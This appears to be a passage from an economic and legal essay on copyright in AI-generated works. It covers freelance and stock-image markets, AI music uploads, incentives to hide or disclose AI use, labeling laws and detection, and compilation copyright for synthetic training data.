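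Gans prefers a third rule, under which developers may train on everything and a creator who later suffers harm above some threshold can recover her lost profits. This gives her more reason to do good work than free training does, and the developer still gets all the data. A lower threshold gives a better result, provided that the damages do not bankrupt the developer. The cost of proving harm would make the rule less attractive. In an early draft, Gans also considered small AI models built on a few identifiable sources, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series. The two sides can negotiate in such cases, and copyright is better than free training because it encourages the creator to invest before the bargaining starts.

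His damages rule would not solve the shortage of training data that Yang and Zhang describe, because it only restores what a creator would have earned if AI had never taken her customers. In their example, all creators choose AI even when φ is 1 and they can earn the full 0.6x − 0.3 by hand. To get new human work from them, someone would also have to pay for its value as training data.

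## Does lack of ownership hold back the use of AI outputs?

In Yang and Zhang's model, people earn less from AI works when they can't own them, so fewer people use AI. The closest thing to a real test comes from freelancing platforms, where clients hire people for single jobs such as designing a logo. In August 2023, a federal district court ruled that Stephen Thaler could not copyright his machine-made picture. *AI Art in the Gig Economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) found that prices for AI art projects on major platforms then fell by about 32%. Yang and Zhang cite this result as evidence of how much money depends on this part of copyright law.

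### Freelance prices

A fall of this size makes sense if clients were paying partly for the power to stop copying. If a client would pay $100 for a logo that competitors may not copy and $68 for the same logo without that protection, exclusivity is worth $32 to her. But many clients want a picture for one blog post and don't care who else uses it. If such clients accounted for half of the spending and kept paying the same prices, the other clients must have paid 64% less. That seems too large a drop, since trademark law can still protect a business's logo when no one owns the copyright.

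The ruling also changed the law very little. Six months earlier, the Copyright Office had refused to protect the AI-made images in *Zarya of the Dawn*. Thaler himself said his picture had no human author, whereas a freelancer may edit the images she delivers. A client who had followed the subject had little reason to pay less in September 2023 than in July. Many clients had probably never thought about copyright in AI art until they read about the case. The drop in prices may therefore reflect how clients reacted to the news, which may differ from what copyright was worth to them.

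Image generators were also improving quickly. OpenAI released DALL-E 3, which followed prompts much better than its predecessor, within about two months of the ruling. Better generators lower the price of AI art because freelancers need less time for each job and clients can do more of the work themselves. Comparing AI art with hand-drawn art would not fully separate this effect from the ruling's, because better generators affect AI projects most.

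Freelancers in Bangladesh describe falling prices without mentioning copyright. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Sajjad Hossain, a student and former graphic designer, recalls an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. Designers now charge $1 to $3. He blames inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then template sites such as Canva, and AI. Another freelancer's client justified a low offer by saying he could do the job with AI too, and that threat was enough to lower the price. Freelancers may not know everything their clients are thinking, but these accounts show that logo prices can fall by 40% or more for reasons unrelated to ownership.

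A lower price also doesn't mean that people use AI art less. The price could fall because clients want it less, which would also reduce the number of jobs, or because AI makes it cheaper to produce, which would increase the number of jobs. We can't tell which happened from the 32% figure alone, and some clients may have been glad to pay a third less for a picture they couldn't own.

According to Economics Online's *AI video generation is lowering barriers to entry in the gig economy*, freelancers' total earnings from AI video generation and editing on the platform Upwork were 329% higher in 2025 than the year before, even though American law gives clients little right to footage that a model generated. The growth may have started from a low base, though. A freelancer who cuts clips together can also own the selection and arrangement, so her client may receive a thin copyright in the finished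 video.

### What an exclusivity clause can do

Suppose a cereal company pays an agency $20,000 for a cartoon mascot. In the contract, the agency assigns all its rights in the mascot to the company and promises not to sell it to anyone else. If an illustrator drew the mascot, the company receives a copyright and can sue a toy maker who copies the mascot, even though the toy maker never signed the contract.

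If the agency generated the mascot from a few prompts, it has no copyright to assign under American law. The clause still stops the agency from selling the same mascot to a rival cereal company, but it does not bind the toy maker. If the agency promised that the company would own the copyright, the company can sue the agency for breaking that promise and may get its $20,000 back, but the toys will stay on sale.

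Trademark law fills part of the gap. It protects signs that tell customers who is selling something, whether a person or a machine drew them. A bakery with an AI-made logo can stop another bakery from using one that customers might confuse with it, which is most of what a business wants from a logo. A character is harder to protect this way because much of its value lies in stories, games and toys. Someone who puts a cereal mascot in a comic strip, for example, may not confuse anyone about who makes the cereal.

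The company can also get a copyright by paying for some human work. Lamia Siddiqua, a designer who also appears in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, says many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it to her as the brief, and she has to redo it "in our own way". Copyright covers her version if she makes her own creative choices, and she can assign that copyright to the client, but it covers almost nothing if she traces the AI image closely.

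This limits how much the lack of ownership can cost someone who wants a single design. If redrawing the mascot costs $500, the lack of copyright in the AI version need not cost the company much more than that. The company can still use AI for the first 50 sketches, where it saves the most time. A game studio that needs 20,000 background objects is worse off, because redrawing them all would cost more than AI had saved.

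A client also has trouble knowing how much redrawing is enough. The New York State Bar Association article *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* treats this question as still open. A cautious company will pay for more human work than the law turns out to require, or will avoid AI for that job.

The table compares several uses, assuming that a model made the whole output and that nobody has a copyright in it.

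| Use | What a stranger could copy | What still protects the business |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Nothing, unless it leaks | Secrecy |
| Software on the company's own servers | The features, but not the code | Secrecy |
| Logo | The design | Trademark law, against confusing uses |
| Character | The design, for toys, comics and games | Trademark law, in part |
| Stock picture | The picture | The website's terms and the convenience of buying there |

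A company that uses AI to summarize its meetings loses nothing by not owning the summaries, since competitors won't see them. But for characters and stock pictures, the power to stop copying is most of what the owner sells. If lack of ownership strongly deterred people from using AI outputs, AI pictures should have done badly on stock picture websites.

### A picture library that admitted AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these websites, which offers almost half a billion pictures and videos to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and every picture costs the same. The artist gets a third of the net price, so on a $30 plan for ten pictures she earns about $1 for each picture a subscriber uses.

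In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labeled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. Mainly because of copyright concerns, the platform excluded AI images from its branded section, which contains pictures that show real brands or are meant for news. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a separate market and compared about 1,450 ordinary markets, such as "tennis ball", with 395 markets for brands such as Starbucks, where AI images were not allowed. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

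Relative to the branded markets, the number of new images each month rose by 78% and total sales by 39%. Production of images made without AI fell by about 20%, their sales fell by roughly a third, and about 23% of the artists who made them left. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg suggests that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones. The quality of images made without AI did rise slightly, but their sales also became more concentrated, so some of the artists who left must have had a real share of the market.

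The growth in total sales is less certain than the loss to human artists. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that every sale took place in the month the image appeared. When they instead spread sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, total sales rose by only about 12%, while sales of images made without AI still fell by about a third. Artists who gave up on ordinary pictures may also have moved into the branded markets, which would make the difference between the two groups larger than AI alone had made it. Goldberg and Lam got largely similar results when they chose the comparison markets in other ways.

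This study compares markets with and without AI images, so it can't show how many more AI images people would have uploaded if they had owned them. But it does show that sellers produced many AI images, and that buyers paid to use them, while American law gave the images little or no protection. Production increased most in small markets, where there may have been too few buyers to cover a photographer's costs. A seller who spends a few minutes on a picture can profit from a handful of $1 payments, so she has little need to stop copiers, and the argument from cheap production seems to hold here.

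It is less clear what the buyers thought they were getting. Goldberg and Lam doubt that many of them will generate their own pictures, because the platform mainly adds reputable sourcing and copyright. The platform requires sellers to own everything they upload. An American seller probably can't truthfully promise that about an unedited AI image, but the platform accepts such images anyway. Buyers may be paying for a good search engine and some assurance that they won't be sued. They may also not know that they could often copy the picture for free.

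Stock buyers also need exclusivity less than they might seem to. An ordinary subscription lets other subscribers use the same picture, and buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used. But the platform has so many pictures that 73% have never sold, and most of the rest have probably sold only once. A buyer therefore usually gets a picture to herself, and AI images add to the supply that makes this possible.

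Because prices were fixed, a drop in what buyers would pay for unowned pictures could not lower the price, as it could on the freelancing platforms. It could only reduce sales, and sales did not fall. The two findings are compatible because a client who commissions a logo wants something of her own, while a subscriber wants a decent picture quickly.

AI images have also spread where their makers could not expect to own them under any rule. Kim, Jin and Lee, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a website where illustrators post their work, much of it showing characters from games and cartoons such as Pokémon. Someone who generates a picture of a Pokémon character is using a character that a company already owns. After AI generators arrived, illustrators uploaded less, and those who drew the characters that AI users favored cut their uploads most. Illustrators more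 exposed to AI also avoided the tags common on AI images and began to draw a wider range of characters. Their illustrations received fewer bookmarks, and illustrators need an audience to earn money whether or not they own the character.

### Music without owners

The music streaming service Deezer has software that detects songs made entirely by AI. In November 2025 it was receiving more than 50,000 of these songs a day, about 34% of all uploads (Deezer, 2025). By April 2026 the number had reached almost 75,000, or 44% (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). By July it was nearly 90,000, and on peak days AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

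By these figures, uploads of all other music stayed at about 95,000 tracks a day between November and April. AI music, unlike AI images in the picture library, therefore added to the supply without visibly reducing the number of tracks from musicians. But the other tracks include songs made with some help from AI, so uploads of entirely human-made music may still have fallen.

Few people listen to AI tracks. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which found that 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services pay according to how often a song is played, so a fraudster can upload songs and have software play them repeatedly. AI suits this fraud because it makes it easy to produce many songs, and a thousand songs with a few plays each attract less suspicion than one song with a huge number. If the fraudulent share has stayed the same, genuine listening to AI tracks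 makes up less than 0.5% of Deezer streams.

The people behind these uploads don't need copyright, because nobody wants to copy a song that is played only by software. A large part of the growth in AI music is therefore not evidence of whether ordinary musicians would make more AI songs if they could own them. Deezer refuses to pay for the fraudulent streams, which should reduce the incentive to upload such songs more than any change in copyright could.

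The low figure for genuine listening is not a fair measure of demand either. Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that by October 2026 Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and planned a switch that would let users exclude AI music from their searches. A song that Deezer never recommends will find few listeners, whoever owns it. Some listeners have found AI songs anyway. In Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 74% of streaming users didn't think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data indicated that 57% did.

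Other businesses have excluded AI work more completely. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the music store Bandcamp banned AI-generated music in January 2026, San Diego Comic-Con banned AI art from its 2026 event, and Sweden's official music chart stopped accepting AI-generated entries. Spotify preferred labels on AI music to a filter. A broader property right would not get an AI song onto Bandcamp or into the Swedish chart. For music, these decisions by stores and streaming services probably limit the use of AI outputs more than the lack of copyright does.

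Ownership would matter more if an AI song became a hit. A rival could lawfully sell the same recording or use it in an advertisement without paying, unless a person had contributed enough to hold a copyright in part of it. A record company that plans to spend a million dollars promoting one song has good reason to want a human songwriter or singer involved.

### Software

Software companies have adopted AI more thoroughly than music companies, even though the same rule on human authorship applies to code. According to an article in Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, steering a model does not make anyone the author of the code. DeepMind therefore may not own much of the code it produces this way, but it still uses AI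 to write it.

A company that doesn't own the code it generates with AI has little reason to stop using it. Code that stays on the company's own servers is hard to copy, and trade secret law punishes anyone who steals it. An employee who generates a small program to tidy up a spreadsheet has even less to lose from not owning it.

A company that sells programs for customers to install is more exposed to copying. It usually ships the finished program but not the source code, the version that programmers write and read. Rebuilding the source code from the finished program used to take great skill and patience. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which had previously taken teams of volunteers years. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had also appeared. TechSpot explained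 that the work suits AI agents because a computer can check each attempt against the original program.

These hobbyists are another example of people who make AI outputs they are unlikely to own. They may also be infringing the copyright of the company that made the game. They do it anyway, mostly for the pleasure of having a game they can study and modify.

Their success also creates a problem for companies that sell AI-written programs. Keeping the source code secret partly made up for the lack of copyright, because rebuilding it was slow. If AI can rebuild it cheaply, a rival can take an unowned program apart, change it and sell it. A company that wrote its program by hand could sue over the copied code. But neither company can stop a rival from asking a model to write a new program with the same features, because copyright does not cover what a program does.

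Companies will probably respond by moving more software onto their own servers, where nobody can take it apart. This protects them, but customers then need a subscription and an internet connection to use something they might once have bought outright.

Freelance programmers have found some work finishing software that clients started with AI tools. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Faisal Chowdhury describes clients who build "60 to 70%" of a project with these tools and then get stuck. These clients need someone who can finish the program, and a copyright in the part they have already built would not help them.

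### Who people think should own AI art

Lack of ownership can discourage people from using AI outputs only if they know about it. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) asked 432 Americans who should hold the rights to AI-generated images. They ran the study as an art competition. Some participants made a portrait, a landscape or an abstract picture with DALL-E 3, and others judged the results, some of them after making a picture of their own. The ten best entries went on display on a website and earned their makers $25 each. Participants who made a picture spent about six minutes on it on average.

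For each picture, participants chose who should have the right to display and copy it, and they could choose several parties. More than 60% chose the person who wrote the prompts, and about half chose the artists whose work was used to train the model. Only a third thought the company that developed the model should have commercial rights. For commercial use, about 9% thought anyone should be free to display or copy the picture, which is close to the American rule for an unedited image. For non-commercial use, about 58% thought anyone should be free to display it, and 47% thought anyone should be free to copy it.

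Support for the artists may partly reflect how Lima and colleagues described the technology. Before the task, they told participants that these models learn patterns from human-made paintings and photographs, which may have brought the artists to mind. The participants were also paid volunteers from a survey website, with little at stake. But the low support for free commercial use was consistent across the groups, except that people who had made a picture were more willing to let anyone display it than people who had judged the same picture after making their own.

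On a scale from 0 to 10, the makers scored their own pictures 1.7 to 2 points higher than other participants did, yet they were no more likely than the judges to claim the rights for themselves. Six minutes of work may be too little to make people feel possessive, especially if they want others to see the result. This fits the behavior of sellers in the picture library, who uploaded large numbers of AI images without much protection.

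Lima and colleagues asked participants who should own the pictures. They did not ask who participants thought owned them, or whether they would use AI less if nobody did. But someone who expects to own a picture, and has read in the developer's terms that she does, has no reason to use AI less. She may learn that she doesn't own the picture only when a stranger copies it and she asks a lawyer for help.

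Film studios, publishers and large agencies consult their lawyers before using AI outputs. They also sell characters, books and designs whose value depends on preventing copying, so they have the strongest reason to limit their use of AI or to pay people to rework what it produces. A shopkeeper who generates a logo on her phone might have just as much to lose from copying, but she is much less likely to know it.

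## Does denying ownership encourage people to hide their use of AI?

People who know that they can't own an unedited AI output can still use AI without telling anyone. Saying nothing doesn't give them a copyright, but few people who see a picture can tell how it was made, and most will probably assume that someone owns it.

### When hiding pays

Suppose an illustrator earns H for a picture that passes as her own drawing, and A for the same picture if the client knows that an AI model made it. If she hides this, the client finds out with probability q. She then loses L, which covers any refund, fine and lost future work. On average she earns H − qL by hiding and A by telling him, so hiding pays when

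H − A > qL

Say H is $100 and A is $68. If the client finds out, she refunds the $100 and loses later jobs worth another $100 to her, so L is $200. At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding costs her $20 on average and gains her $32. If the chance is above 16%, she does better to tell him.

Suppose $20 of the $32 gap reflects the copyright the client doesn't get, and the other $12 reflects his preference for a person's drawing. Full copyright in AI outputs would then shrink the gap to $12.

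| Chance of discovery | Expected loss from hiding | If nobody owns AI outputs | If AI outputs get full copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | Hides | Hides |
| 10% | $20 | Hides | Tells the client |
| 20% | $40 | Tells the client | Tells the client |

Ownership changes her decision only when the expected loss is between $12 and $32. These figures are made up, and it is unknown how real clients' discounts divide between the two causes. The calculation also leaves out conscience, since some freelancers would tell the client no matter how much money they lost.

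### Registering a copyright in the United States

The temptation to hide AI use is clearest in copyright registration, because applicants who disclose it must give up their claim to the AI-made parts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose and exclude AI-generated content that is more than trivial, and to say what the human author contributed.

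The U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), a webinar transcript, explains that applicants must disclose AI material that would have earned copyright if a person had made it. For example, an illustrator who draws a car and a deer and has a model add a forest must disclose the forest, but not her use of AI to sharpen the picture or turn the background from green to blue. The disclosure can be a few words long and doesn't have to identify which drawings came from the model. So a competitor who looks up the registration may learn that some of the artwork is free to copy, but not which parts.

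Officials also said that authors can lawfully avoid disclosure by registering the human work before adding any AI material. An author who writes a book in Spanish and has a model translate it into English can register the Spanish text alone. Anyone who copies the English version infringes the copyright in the Spanish text.

An applicant who fails to disclose AI material as required risks losing the registration. The Copyright Office can cancel it, and a judge in a lawsuit may disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the truth would have led the Office to refuse registration. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that an honest mistake about the facts or the law doesn't count as knowing, though deliberately avoiding the truth can. Knowingly making a false statement on an important point is also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500. Even if the registration remains valid,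 it doesn't protect the AI-made parts.

The Office has little means of catching applicants who hide their use of AI. It receives roughly half a million applications a year, and its examiners took the original application for *Zarya of the Dawn* "at face value". They found out about the AI images only when the author announced on social media that she had registered her AI artwork. Jason Allen's application didn't mention Midjourney either, but his prize-winning picture had made national news. Both artists had talked openly about using AI, so their cases are little help in estimating the chance of catching someone who keeps quiet. The Office also said in the webinar that it was not generally reviewing old registrations.

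Wang and Turner Lee point out that the Office can't separate AI material from human material unless applicants disclose it, and that applicants have reason not to. They add that an artist who has worked closely with a model may sincerely regard its output as her own. So some applicants who fail to disclose AI material won't be trying to hide it.

By June 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office knew of fewer than 100 claims for works with generative AI content. *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, reports that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which the applicant disclaimed AI material. The Office's *Facts at a Glance* lists 415,780 registrations for fiscal year 2025. At that yearly rate, claims with disclaimed AI material make up about half a percent of all registrations since the 2023 guidance.

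That looks low given how quickly AI use spread in that period, but it doesn't prove widespread concealment. Minor uses need no disclosure, some applicants will have registered their human drafts first, and people who generate pictures in bulk have little reason to pay a fee for each one. Some applicants are probably failing to disclose AI use, but the figures can't show how many.

Hidden use of AI is unlikely to be discovered at registration but much more likely to come out in a lawsuit. A company accused of copying a picture has a strong reason to ask how its supposed author made it, and American courts can order her to hand over drafts and files. A dishonest owner therefore does best if she never sues. She can still send a threatening letter or ask a website to remove a copy, and neither step requires a registration. A false removal request can make her liable for damages, but only if someone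 suspects that it is false. People who could lawfully have used the picture lose out if they take it down.

### What disclosure costs

Hwang and Yang (2025), in *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure*, collected 2024 data on freelancers from Upwork and from Behance, a website where creative professionals show their work. Among 7,149 creative freelancers, those who declared using AI charged less per project and per hour than those who did not, and the gap in project prices remained among creators with similar numbers of followers. By contrast, among 2,000 Upwork freelancers in non-creative jobs, those who advertised AI skills earned more.

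Some of the price gap in creative work probably reflects differences between freelancers who declare AI use and those who don't. Those who declared it were less popular, and a computer model that scores visual appeal rated their work lower. About 1.5% of the creators sold both AI-assisted work and work they described as made without AI, and they charged similar prices for both. This hints that the label itself lowers prices less than the comparison between people suggests, but with so few creators, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap. The data also count freelancers who use AI secretly as non-users. If they charge the same as everyone else in that group, they already gain from hiding their AI use.

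*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them lower for beauty, novelty and meaning, when they were labeled as AI. It also summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell even among participants who already suspected AI use, so an author whose readers suspect it may still gain by not confirming it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

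One likely reason is that people judge quality partly by how much effort they think went into a work, as *Know Your Author* (2026) explains. The reason for using AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment on news pictures in which people responded better when a publisher said it had generated an image to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

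The evidence on how disclosing AI use affects what people pay is weaker than the evidence on ratings and trust. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but they didn't have to spend any money. Subscribers to the picture library that Goldberg and Lam studied bought many labeled AI images at the same price as photographs. Sales calls provide better evidence. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which customers responded about equally to human and automated sales agents until they learned that the agent was a chatbot, after which they bought much less. However, buying from a chatbot is very different from buying an AI-generated picture.

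People can often hide their use of AI without lying, just by not mentioning it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who see unlabeled art tend to attribute the works they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. The creator of a very good AI picture can therefore let viewers assume a human made it, and also has the most to lose from a label. If the best AI work goes unlabeled for this reason, the labeled work that buyers see will be worse on average, and they will learn to expect less of it. In Hwang and Yang's data, declared AI work has lower visual appeal, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove it.

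### How labels change the value of unlabeled work

When only some items carry a warning label, people find the unlabeled ones more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this effect, which researchers found with warnings on disputed content, persists even after they explain the labeling policy to participants. If AI labels work similarly, partial labeling lowers A and raises H, and people who ignore the rules benefit when others follow them.

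Suspicion, however, reduces the incentive to hide AI use. In another experiment in the same paper, people read the same Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Amazon's bookshop is such a mixture, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* studies reviewers who suspect AI in books that carry no label. An honest novelist can therefore lose readers because other authors hide their AI use. As suspicion spreads, buyers no longer fully believe anyone, so H falls too and there is less to gain from hiding.

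### Rules that reward or require disclosure

The Beijing Internet Court's 2025 decision gives users in China a reason to admit using AI. A user who wants copyright in an AI-generated image must be ready to produce her prompts and drafts, which she can't do while insisting that she drew it by hand. American law creates the opposite incentive, because she can nominally claim more if she doesn't mention the model. But the Chinese rule matters only when a dispute reaches a judge, so a user can save her prompts and still tell customers that she drew the picture herself.

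Labeling laws don't depend on who owns the output. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on outputs that might mislead the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that host the material must check for the hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or conceal a label. A customer may ask for an output without the visible label but then becomes responsible for adding it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

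Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark outputs in a form that software can read. The requirement applied to new systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2. Other parts of Article 50 require people to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These disclosure rules don't require a designer who sells an AI-made logo to tell her client that AI made it.

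California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool that checks for them. A 2025 amendment set August 2, 2026 as the law's starting date and gave large online platforms duties from 2027, including a ban on knowingly removing information about a file's origin.

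It makes sense to make companies responsible for marking AI outputs, because a developer gains almost nothing when one customer's picture passes as human-made. Some customers would prefer a service that leaves no mark, but if every provider has to add marks, none of them loses business by doing so. The rules are much harder to enforce against someone who runs an openly published model on her own computer.

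### Would labels survive if labeled work earned less?

Platforms that show the labels also take a share of what creators earn, so they bear part of the cost when a label drives viewers away. Wu and colleagues model a platform such as YouTube, on which each creator can work by hand, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. A labeled AI work keeps a fraction f of its value v, and f differs from creator to creator. The platform's software detects hidden AI work with probability β. When it does, viewers multiply the work's value by a further fraction k and the platform imposes a penalty p. A creator who uses AI will hide it when

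v(1 − f) > β[v(1 − fk) + p]

The left side is what she would lose from a label, and the right side is the chance of detection times everything she loses if the platform exposes her. This is the same inequality as the illustrator's. Wu and colleagues set β at 0.6 and k at 0.8 for their figures. At those values and with no penalty, hiding beats disclosing for any creator who would lose more than about 23% of a work's value to a label. With a penalty of 30% of the work's value, the threshold rises to 58%.

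In general, creators whose audiences are most hostile to AI work by hand, those with the most tolerant audiences use AI and disclose it, and those in between use AI and hide it. The platform could stop the hiding with a large enough penalty, but once AI work is very good, exposing and punishing it costs the platform revenue, and the most profitable penalty falls to zero. The platform prefers to require disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. Required disclosure makes AI use more visible in every version of the model, and it always lowers creators' total profit.

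In the model, a platform that follows its own interest may stop enforcing its labeling rules just as AI work becomes hard to recognize. The model probably exaggerates this, because it assumes that viewers who catch a creator hiding AI use will discount only that creator's work. Real viewers may lose faith in the whole platform, which would give it more reason to enforce its rules. The model also leaves out ownership. If creators earn less from labeled work because nobody owns it, more of them would hide their use of AI in the model.

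Labeling works best when people lose little by disclosing their use of AI. In Goldberg and Lam's picture library, labeled images earned the same royalty as any others, so most sellers had little reason to hide their use of AI. But the branded section excluded AI images, which gave sellers who wanted to reach that market a reason to leave the label off.

### How well detection works

The chance of being caught hiding AI use depends mostly on detection software, because people are bad at recognizing AI work themselves. The paper on face evaluation cites studies of art and poetry in which participants did little better than guessing whether a person or an AI had made a work. Software wasn't much better at first. Wu and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which leading detectors were often right less than 80% of the time.

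A detector that is right 80% of the time is too weak to support serious penalties. Suppose 1,000 people submit pictures to a competition and 100 of them used AI. The detector catches 80 of the AI users but also accuses 180 of the 900 people who didn't use it. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a wrongly accused creator can always prove she didn't use AI, at no cost. If she can't, a platform has to keep the penalty small or punish many innocent people severely.

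Text detectors have since improved considerably. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several on passages by people and by AI models, and the best wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 human passages while catching nearly all the AI text. At that error rate, the competition would have had four or five false accusations instead of 180. Deezer's removal of AI tracks from its recommendations depends on similar progress in music. Short passages and text that a person has heavily revised are harder to classify.

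A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer's system adds to an output so that software can recognize it later. It can give strong evidence that a particular system made something, but its absence proves nothing, since many models add no watermark. Watermarks also don't always survive deliberate attempts to remove them. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, tested several leading image watermarks against a removal attack, and the most durable one remained detectable in only 43% of cases. Watermarks work well for users who never try to remove them, and less well against people with money at stake. The more an AI label lowers a work's price, the more people will have a financial reason to remove the watermark.

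A copyright claim depends on which creative choices the author made, and only records or testimony can show that. Detection software may show that a model generated a paragraph, but not whether the author dictated its content in detail or typed a three-word prompt. Yang and Zhang's assumption that people can tell human work from AI work is therefore safer for songs generated entirely by AI than for the mixed work that professionals increasingly produce.

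### Would full ownership end the hiding?

People also hide AI use when ownership can't be the reason. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used detection tools, which make mistakes, on American campaign material and flagged 6.5% of it as AI-generated. Candidates hardly ever disclosed this, and only one website said directly that AI had generated its content. The paper doesn't assess whether any campaign broke a state law. Campaigns want people to copy their messages, so copyright can't explain why candidates didn't disclose their AI use. They evidently saw little to gain from telling voters.

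The experiments also support this, since participants gave lower ratings to paintings labeled as AI-made even though they had no prospect of owning them. Freelancers have another reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it helps clients who argue for lower prices by saying that AI could do the job, as a client does in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Full copyright in AI outputs would not change any of this.

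Clients get no more copyright in the AI-written parts of a market analysis than in the AI-generated parts of an illustration, yet freelancers in non-creative jobs did better when they advertised AI. Their clients presumably want a correct answer and don't mind who owns the wording. This could mean that buyers' tastes decide most cases, or that ownership matters mainly for creative work, where people pay to control copies.

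Denying ownership probably encourages hiding most where a buyer will pay nothing for work it can't own. Publishers generally require a novelist to promise that she wrote the book and owns the rights. Suppose a novelist who used AI is offered a $10,000 advance by a publisher that would reject a novel it couldn't own. If she hid her use of AI and the publisher found out, she would have to return the advance and pay $5,000 in costs. She would then gain money on average by hiding it as long as the chance of discovery was below two-thirds. If she only had to return the advance, she would gain on average at any chance short of certainty, because she would earn nothing by telling the truth. Full copyright would remove the publisher's legal objection, so she could admit using AI and still sell the book if the publisher thought readers would buy it.

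The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI material because it can't register that material. If AI outputs received full copyright, the Office would no longer need to ask, and disclosures like the 7,000 now in its public records would stop.

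## Can a curated collection of AI outputs be protected and sold as training data?

A company that sells AI outputs as training data has no reason to hide that a model wrote them, unlike an illustrator, who may gain by hiding that a model drew her picture. The company's customers are AI developers, who want to know which model wrote the data and how the company checked it. But nobody owns the individual items, so the company has to protect the collection or earn its money some other way.

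*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) adopts a Royal Society report's definition of synthetic data as data generated with a purpose-built model or algorithm to solve a data science task. Some of it imitates sensitive records, such as patients' files, so that researchers can work without the real ones. AI developers mostly want data to train models, and they pay for its effect on the model rather than for the pleasure of reading it.

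Suppose a firm sells science and medicine questions with their answers. A model writes a million pairs at a cent each, about what Stanford University researchers paid in 2023, when an OpenAI model wrote 52,000 training examples for them for less than $500. Software discards 970,000 pairs that are repetitive, trivial or plainly wrong. Experts paid $48 an hour then spend five minutes on each of the remaining 30,000 and keep the 20,000 that are correct. Generating the pairs costs $10,000 and checking them costs $120,000, so each pair the firm can sell costs it $6.50.

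### Feist and thin copyright

The Supreme Court's 1991 ruling in *Feist v. Rural* determines most of what American law offers this firm. Feist wanted to publish one phone book for an area that 11 telephone companies served, and offered to pay each of them for its listings. Only Rural refused, and a trial court later found that it had wanted to keep a rival out of yellow pages advertising. Feist took the listings anyway, hired people to check 4,935 of them, and added street addresses to many. Of the 46,878 listings Feist published, 1,309 were still identical to Rural's, including four for subscribers Rural had invented to catch copiers. Rural lost even though Feist had clearly copied its listings.

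Justice O'Connor's opinion in Feist v. Rural starts from the rule that nobody is the author of a fact, because the first person to report a fact has discovered it rather than created it. Someone who collects facts can still have copyright in the collection if she chose or arranged them independently and with a minimal degree of creativity. O'Connor expected most collections to pass this test. Rural's phone book failed because it listed every subscriber's name, town and number in alphabetical order, as people expect a phone book to do.

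Even a compiler whose selection or arrangement is original gets only a thin copyright, so a rival may use the same facts if it selects and arranges them differently. Although AI outputs aren't necessarily facts, and some of the firm's million answers are false, the firm is in the same position as Rural because it didn't write them.

### Two registrations

The U.S. Copyright Office first applied this reasoning to a well-known AI work with the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*, the author's lawyer argued that she was the author of the pictures because Midjourney was merely a tool, and also that the comic was a compilation. The Office accepted the second argument, finding that she had made creative choices in selecting the pictures and arranging them and the text on each page. In February 2023 it canceled the registration and issued a narrower one.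 The Office says it has made multiple similar registrations since.

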